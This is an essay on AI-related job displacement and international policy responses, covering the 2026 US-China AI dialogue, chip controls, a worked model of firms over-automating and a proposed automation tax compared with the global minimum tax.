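Workers who want limits on AI at their own workplace may not need a treaty. Nurses can win these limits in a contract regardless of what hospitals in other countries do. Call-centre workers are more exposed to foreign competition, because a company that could not use AI in Ohio might lose business to a foreign company that did. But they could ask for a tax on outsourcing or a ban on foreign AI services, which Congress could pass without negotiating with foreign governments. For many workers, protectionism is therefore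 a more familiar alternative to an international agreement.

Fear of catastrophe leads more directly to an international agreement than fear of job loss does, because an AI system that escaped human control in China could harm Americans too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would be open to a pause if other countries could verify it and it was "truly global", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). He thought this unlikely, and instead proposed that democracies regulate the pace of their own AI while holding China back with chip export controls, better security at AI companies and action against firms that copy American models.

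That plan would replace an agreement with pressure on China. The United States could slow down without losing its lead if it could keep China far enough behind. But the same controls give China a reason to distrust American proposals for a joint pause, since it would be agreeing to stop while it was behind.

A coalition of people who fear for their jobs and people who fear extinction could be large enough to win approval for a treaty, but the two groups would disagree about its contents. A ban on training more powerful models would still let companies replace clerks with existing models, while a limit on AI in offices would save some clerks' jobs but would not prevent a laboratory from building something dangerous. A treaty could include both, though each addition would also bring new opponents. Banks, for example, have little reason to fight a ban on superintelligence, but they would fight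 a limit on automating back offices.

A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so Democrats could not approve one without many Republican votes. Some of those votes might come from senators who, like Hawley, are concerned about both job loss and losing control of AI. But Congress itself cannot negotiate with China, and Trump, whose term lasts until January 2029, wants to keep the American lead in AI.

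## Jobs in the US–China talks on AI

President Trump wants to preserve the American lead in AI, but in 2026 his administration agreed to discuss the technology's dangers with China. He and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, both typical steps in a safety agreement. When the governments described the results, they mentioned jobs that exports would create but not jobs that AI might eliminate.

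### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Officials from the two countries had already held such talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must always control nuclear weapons (Sun, 2026, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*). The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says this was mainly because general diplomats ran them, rather than institutions with technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over those models.

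After the Beijing meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, Brookings reports. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The Washington meeting gave the dialogue a name and added a channel for reporting incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would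 have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Bessent set out a fuller agenda on 10 November, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (Reuters, in the Straits Times). After the meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi had not defined "minimum" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026).

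According to China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi similarly called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for permanent human control. The White House's account of the Beijing meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. The table shows what officials said about employment.

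| Meeting | Statement | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | White House fact sheet | American jobs from exports, especially 200 Boeing aircraft |
| Beijing, May | Chinese foreign ministry on the AI dialogue | No mention |
| Washington, September | White House fact sheet, as quoted by Yonhap | No mention in the quoted passages |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent's speech before the meeting, as reported | No mention |
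| Shenzhen, November | Chinese account of the meeting | No mention |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent's interview afterwards, as reported | No mention |

So far the two governments have treated jobs and AI separately. Jobs come up in the trade talks, as something to gain from selling aircraft and crops, while the AI talks are about security. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The leaders may have discussed job loss from AI in private, and the AI dialogue's stated subject, the risks and benefits of AI, is broad enough to include it.

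The trade talks could even displace some workers, because the two countries have proposed lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, mostly consumer goods on the American side. This would be a small first agreement, negotiated alongside one on safety. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle the tariff cuts.

### Chip controls and Trump's speech

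On 16 November, as Trump set off for Asia, the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been getting around earlier limits by renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The new rule restricts exports to those data centres and requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for licences, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

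The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies because the department does not consider them the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could still rent American chips to run software that replaces its customer service staff. The controls may slow the development of Chinese AI, but the government did not design them to slow job losses.

Competition between the United States and China makes an agreement on jobs harder to reach. If American negotiators proposed that both countries slow the use of AI in offices, Chinese officials might suspect another attempt to hold China back. Bessent said after Shenzhen that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. That is plausible, because neither country would lose business by promising to keep a human involved in a missile launch, but either might by promising to keep clerks employed.

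Trump spoke against AI regulation the day he met Xi. He told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him, from press pool reports, as opposing "any form of robust regulation" that would control and stifle the technology. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate it. "Globalist" would single out international rules, while "robust" would also include strong domestic ones. Under either wording, he would reject a treaty that limited how fast companies could replace workers.

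### Should the dialogue include jobs?

On 13 May, just before the Beijing meeting, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued for including jobs in the talks. He says cooperation on military AI is difficult because both countries keep secrets and neither can easily check the other's promises, so he suggests that they do as much as they can on less sensitive subjects. One of these is structural unemployment, in which people cannot find work because the economy no longer needs their skills. The two governments could discuss education, retraining, access to digital infrastructure and how to share the gains from AI. Sun adds that other countries could learn from the results.

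His proposal is modest. The governments would mainly compare their experience, and he suggests no limits on AI or promises to protect particular jobs. American economists, for example, have good evidence on wage insurance, and Chinese courts have considered when a company can dismiss people because of AI.

Two countries can share a problem without needing each other to solve it, which weakens this argument. If a bank in Ohio replaces its clerks with AI, nobody in Guangdong is worse off, whereas an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers people in both countries, whichever one developed it. American officials could study China's buffer periods, and Chinese officials could study American wage insurance, without an agreement. The countries need one only where protecting workers in one country would lose that country business in the other, or where layoffs in one would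 reduce sales in the other.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, prefer a narrow technical agenda. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* similarly argues that government technical experts should conduct the talks. It cites the Cold War, when American and Soviet specialists worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and missile data exchanges. Their governments remained enemies but could agree on how to check a treaty. American and Chinese experts could likewise compare ways of testing whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon.

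The failure of the Geneva talks is a reason to keep the agenda narrow. Asia Society concludes that approval from leaders without officials to do the detailed work produces "a channel, not a process". Specialists in model testing know little about pensions or retraining, so an agenda that included jobs would also need labour and tax officials. Those officials would soon be arguing about subsidies and cheap exports, and a warning about an escaped AI system should not be delayed by a dispute over Chinese factory wages.

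The existing dialogue should therefore probably stay narrow, with jobs discussed elsewhere. The two countries' Board of Trade, set up in May to manage trade in non-sensitive goods, already has a working group on agriculture. A similar group on employment could start with statistics and would not take up the safety experts' time. It might achieve little, since neither president has asked for it, but its failure would not harm the incident channel.

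### Jobs in wider forums

The United Nations dialogue on AI has a broader agenda. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists four themes for its plenary sessions: AI's opportunities and implications, the gap between countries in access to AI, safety, and human rights with human oversight. None of the titles mentions employment, although it would fit under "implications". In consultations before the session, governments gave top priority to building countries' capacity to use AI, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments that mainly want more AI are unlikely to lead a campaign to limit it, even if they also fear unemployment.

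The reported speeches at the APEC summit were about growth. Xi called AI an engine of growth and urged members to use it to upgrade their industries, IANS reported. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, summed up her advice to the leaders as "you snooze, you lose". Castillo and Kurtenbach report that Xi and other Asian leaders wanted AI regulated for equitable growth, among other aims, which is the closest these accounts come to mentioning displaced workers. The speeches are only a partial guide to the summit, which also produced a joint document, the Shenzhen Outlook, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026).

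Britain wants its own agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Employment is not one of the four subjects, though "beneficial use" could include it. The other three describe a safety agreement much like the one the United States and China are discussing.

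### Shared data and notice to workers

If governments did negotiate about jobs, sharing data on them would be the easiest place to start. China's October guidelines and several American bills already aim to collect such data. An agreement could set common definitions, so that both countries measured a fall in customer service hiring, for example, in the same way. When one country automated a job first, the other could then learn from its data.

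The ratifications of the 1919 conventions suggest that countries have long found this sort of commitment easier. But governments control their own statistics and can stop publishing an embarrassing figure, as China did with youth unemployment in 2023. Job advertisements would provide a check because outsiders can count them. They would also show when a company had stopped hiring clerks without dismissing any.

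The next step could be a minimum notice period for workers whom a company plans to replace with AI. The United States already requires most larger employers to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs, and China requires 30 days. An agreement might raise both to 120 days when AI is a main reason for the layoffs.

A government could adopt this notice rule alone without much risk from foreign competition. If a company replaces 100 clerks and saves $25,000 a year on each, it saves $2.5 million a year. Waiting two more months would cost it about $417,000 once, so a foreign rival that gives no notice would gain a small, temporary advantage. Cheating would also be hard to hide, because the workers would know whether they had received notice.

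For the same reason, a treaty would add little beyond encouragement. It would also leave out people whom companies never hire, because only employees receive notice. Slowing automation would require a measure that changes how much companies gain from it, such as a tax.

### Why competing firms may automate too much

The economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas argue for such a tax in *The AI Layoff Trap*. They start from the fact that workers are also customers. When a company replaces a worker with AI, it keeps all the savings on wages, but the worker then spends less, and most of that loss falls on other companies. Each company ignores the losses to others, so together they automate more than is good even for their own profits.

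A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Ten firms sell to the same public. Replacing a clerk with AI saves a firm $20,000 a year after the cost of the software. The clerk finds no new job and cuts spending by $30,000 a year, spread evenly across the ten firms. For simplicity, every dollar of lost sales is also a dollar of lost profit.

The firm that replaces the clerk saves $20,000 and loses $3,000 in sales, so it gains $17,000. The other nine firms lose $27,000 between them. If all ten firms replace one clerk each, every firm saves $20,000 but loses $30,000 in sales, leaving each $10,000 worse off than if none had. Even if they all foresee this, a firm that holds back while the others go ahead still loses $27,000 in sales and saves nothing.

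More competition makes the problem worse. A firm with no competitors would bear the whole $30,000, so it would keep the clerk. With two firms, each would gain $5,000 by replacing a clerk, and with 100 firms, each would gain $19,700.

In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a tax on automation is the only policy that fully corrects this. The tax should equal the sales that other firms lose, which is $27,000 in the example. A firm that replaced a clerk would then be $10,000 worse off, so it would keep the clerk. The tax would not stop all automation. If better software saved $40,000 per clerk, the firm would still gain $10,000 after the tax and its own lost sales, so it would replace the clerk.

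Other policies fail because they do not remove a firm's incentive to replace workers. A basic income supports everyone's spending, but a firm does not pay more towards it when it replaces another clerk. A profit tax takes the same share whether the profit comes from software or staff, so replacing the clerk is still more profitable. Retraining can reduce the damage by getting some people back to work, but does not remove the incentive. A voluntary agreement among firms would collapse because each would gain by breaking it.

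The result depends on displaced workers continuing to spend less. If the clerk found a similar job within a month, other firms would lose very little. They would also lose less if the owners of the automating firm spent their extra profits at the same shops, although people with high incomes usually save more of any extra money. The model therefore applies when AI displaces people faster than the economy creates work for them. Otherwise, a tax would mainly discourage useful technology.

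### The same problem across a border

Falk and Tsoukalas mention that a tax in one country could push automation abroad. Their argument also suggests another reason for governments to coordinate: displaced workers buy fewer imports. The following extension is not in their paper, and its numbers are also invented.

Suppose five of the ten firms are in country X and five are in country Y. A clerk who loses a job in X spends $18,000 less on goods from X and $12,000 less on goods from Y. For a clerk in Y, the amounts are reversed. A government that cares only about its own firms' profits will compare the $20,000 in savings with the $18,000 in lost sales at home and conclude that replacing the clerk makes the country $2,000 better off. It ignores the $12,000 that foreign firms lose, much as each firm ignored its competitors' losses.

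The table shows the results when each country either uses a tax to prevent the replacement of one clerk or allows the replacement. The last two columns add price competition, assuming that firms in a country without the tax take $10,000 of sales from firms in a country with it.

| | X, demand only | Y, demand only | X, with competition | Y, with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
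| Only X taxes | −$12,000 | +$2,000 | −$22,000 | +$12,000 |
| Only Y taxes | +$2,000 | −$12,000 | +$12,000 | −$22,000 |
| Neither taxes | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |

Both countries would do better if both taxed automation, but they face a prisoner's dilemma, as in the middle range of the two-country game. Competition raises the reward for abandoning the tax from $2,000 to $12,000, but it doesn't change the results when both countries make the same choice.

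A government acting alone would also set the tax too low. Each of X's five firms bears a fifth of the $18,000 in lost domestic sales, or $3,600. The tax that maximizes the profits of X's firms is the $14,400 borne by the other four firms, and a firm that pays it still gains $2,000 by replacing the clerk. Raising the tax by a little more than $2,000 would prevent the replacement but reduce the combined profits of X's firms, so a government that cares only about those profits would not raise it. The tax would have to rise by $12,000, the amount that Y's firms lose, to reflect the harm to both countries.

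Lost demand is a much weaker argument for a treaty between the United States and China than for one between X and Y. American workers spend only a small part of their income on Chinese goods. If $1,000 of the $30,000 loss fell on foreign firms, the domestic loss would be $29,000, well above the $20,000 in savings, so a government would want the tax even without a treaty. It would hesitate only if it expected to lose more than $9,000 in sales per clerk to foreign competitors that paid no tax. The United States and China would therefore need to coordinate the tax mainly in exporting industries. Belgium and the Netherlands would have a stronger reason to coordinate because they buy far more of each other's goods relative to their size.

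These calculations also leave out the clerk's own loss. A government that gave that loss much weight, because it cared about the clerk or feared a protest, might tax automation regardless of what its neighbours did. As in the earlier game, enough fear of unrest can make a treaty unnecessary.

### The global minimum tax as a test

Governments have tried before to stop each other from competing with low taxes. In 2021 more than 130 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, hosted the negotiations.

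The agreement made it unprofitable for countries to stay out. Suppose a German company earns €100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5 percent. Leaving aside some exemptions, Germany can collect another 10 percent, or €10 million, to bring the rate up to the 15 percent minimum. If Germany did not, other countries where the company operates could. The low-tax country gains little by refusing to raise its rate, because the company pays the money anyway. Most of the European Union and several other rich economies began applying the rules in 2024. Ireland, which had long attracted companies with a 12.5 percent rate, introduced a 15 percent minimum for large groups.

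The United States never wrote the agreement into law. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that it had no force in the country. Republicans in Congress then proposed extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In June, the other members of the G7 group of large rich democracies agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from the main international rules, and the Republicans dropped their proposal. The wider group of countries accepted similar terms in January 2026. Countries can still apply their own minimum taxes to the profits American companies earn within their borders, and the United States has its own separate minimum taxes.

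This record is more encouraging than it may look. Countries that had competed with low rates for decades raised them, and the agreement kept operating after the United States, its most powerful member, rejected it. But the other members kept it going by making an exception for the United States. They had designed the rules to penalize countries that stayed out, and the United States avoided the penalty by threatening to retaliate with a larger one.

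An automation tax could copy the useful part of this design. If X taxed firms for replacing clerks and Y did not, X could charge an equivalent tax on services it imported from Y. Y's firms would lose their price advantage in X's market, though not in other countries. The United States would probably retaliate against this, as it threatened to do over the minimum tax. Exempting American companies would also weaken an automation tax more than it would the minimum tax, because they are among the leading suppliers and users of AI.

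Countries could limit that damage by taxing automation where the work used to be done. France could then tax a bank's Paris office whether the bank was French or American, and regardless of who supplied the software. This resembles the part of the minimum tax that still applies to American companies. Such a tax would not protect a French call centre from competitors in a country without one.

Measuring the automation to be taxed is a greater difficulty. Companies calculate their profits every year, and tax officials have long experience of checking them, but no company's accounts record how many people it would have employed without AI. A government could tax spending on AI services instead, but a hospital that bought software to help its nurses would pay the same rate as an insurer that bought it to replace its clerks. It could tax companies whose payroll fell while their sales grew, but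 that would penalize a firm that became better organized. Each country would also be tempted to define automation so that its own industries paid little.

An automation tax has poor political prospects in both countries. China's October guidelines left out a union official's idea of an extra tax on companies that automate. Several American politicians want to tax AI companies or data centres to pay for help for workers, but those taxes would not necessarily change whether an employer automates a job. If both governments wanted an automation tax, each could make its own conditional on the other's, as France did when it ratified the hours convention. Each government would also collect the revenue at home, an advantage over a limit on automation, which would raise nothing.

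### Limits on the pace of automation

A direct limit on the pace of automation would be the hardest measure to negotiate, though governments have agreed on the pace of job loss before, through textile quotas. For AI, two countries might agree that no large company could replace more than 10 percent of its clerks with software in any year. A company with 1,000 clerks would still have at least 590 after five years, unless it cut posts for other reasons. Many of the other clerks could have retired or changed jobs by then.

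Such a limit would not restrict new companies. A bank that started this year with AI and no clerks would comply because it would have nobody to replace. It could take customers from an older bank that was still paying 590 people. To prevent this, governments would have to set a minimum number of clerks per customer, which would amount to deciding how every bank should do its work.

Checking compliance would require access to staff records. Each government could use its own payroll tax or social insurance data to see whether a domestic company's workforce was shrinking, but for companies in the other country it would have to trust that government's figures or send inspectors. Neither country is likely to let the other's officials look through the records of its banks.

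Some limits would be easy to check. Robotaxis drive on public streets under permits, so a foreign diplomat could estimate fairly well how many were operating in a city. But neither government loses business to the other by limiting its own robotaxis. A government would most need its rival to hold back too if it limited the use of AI for office work in exporting industries, and those limits are much harder to check.
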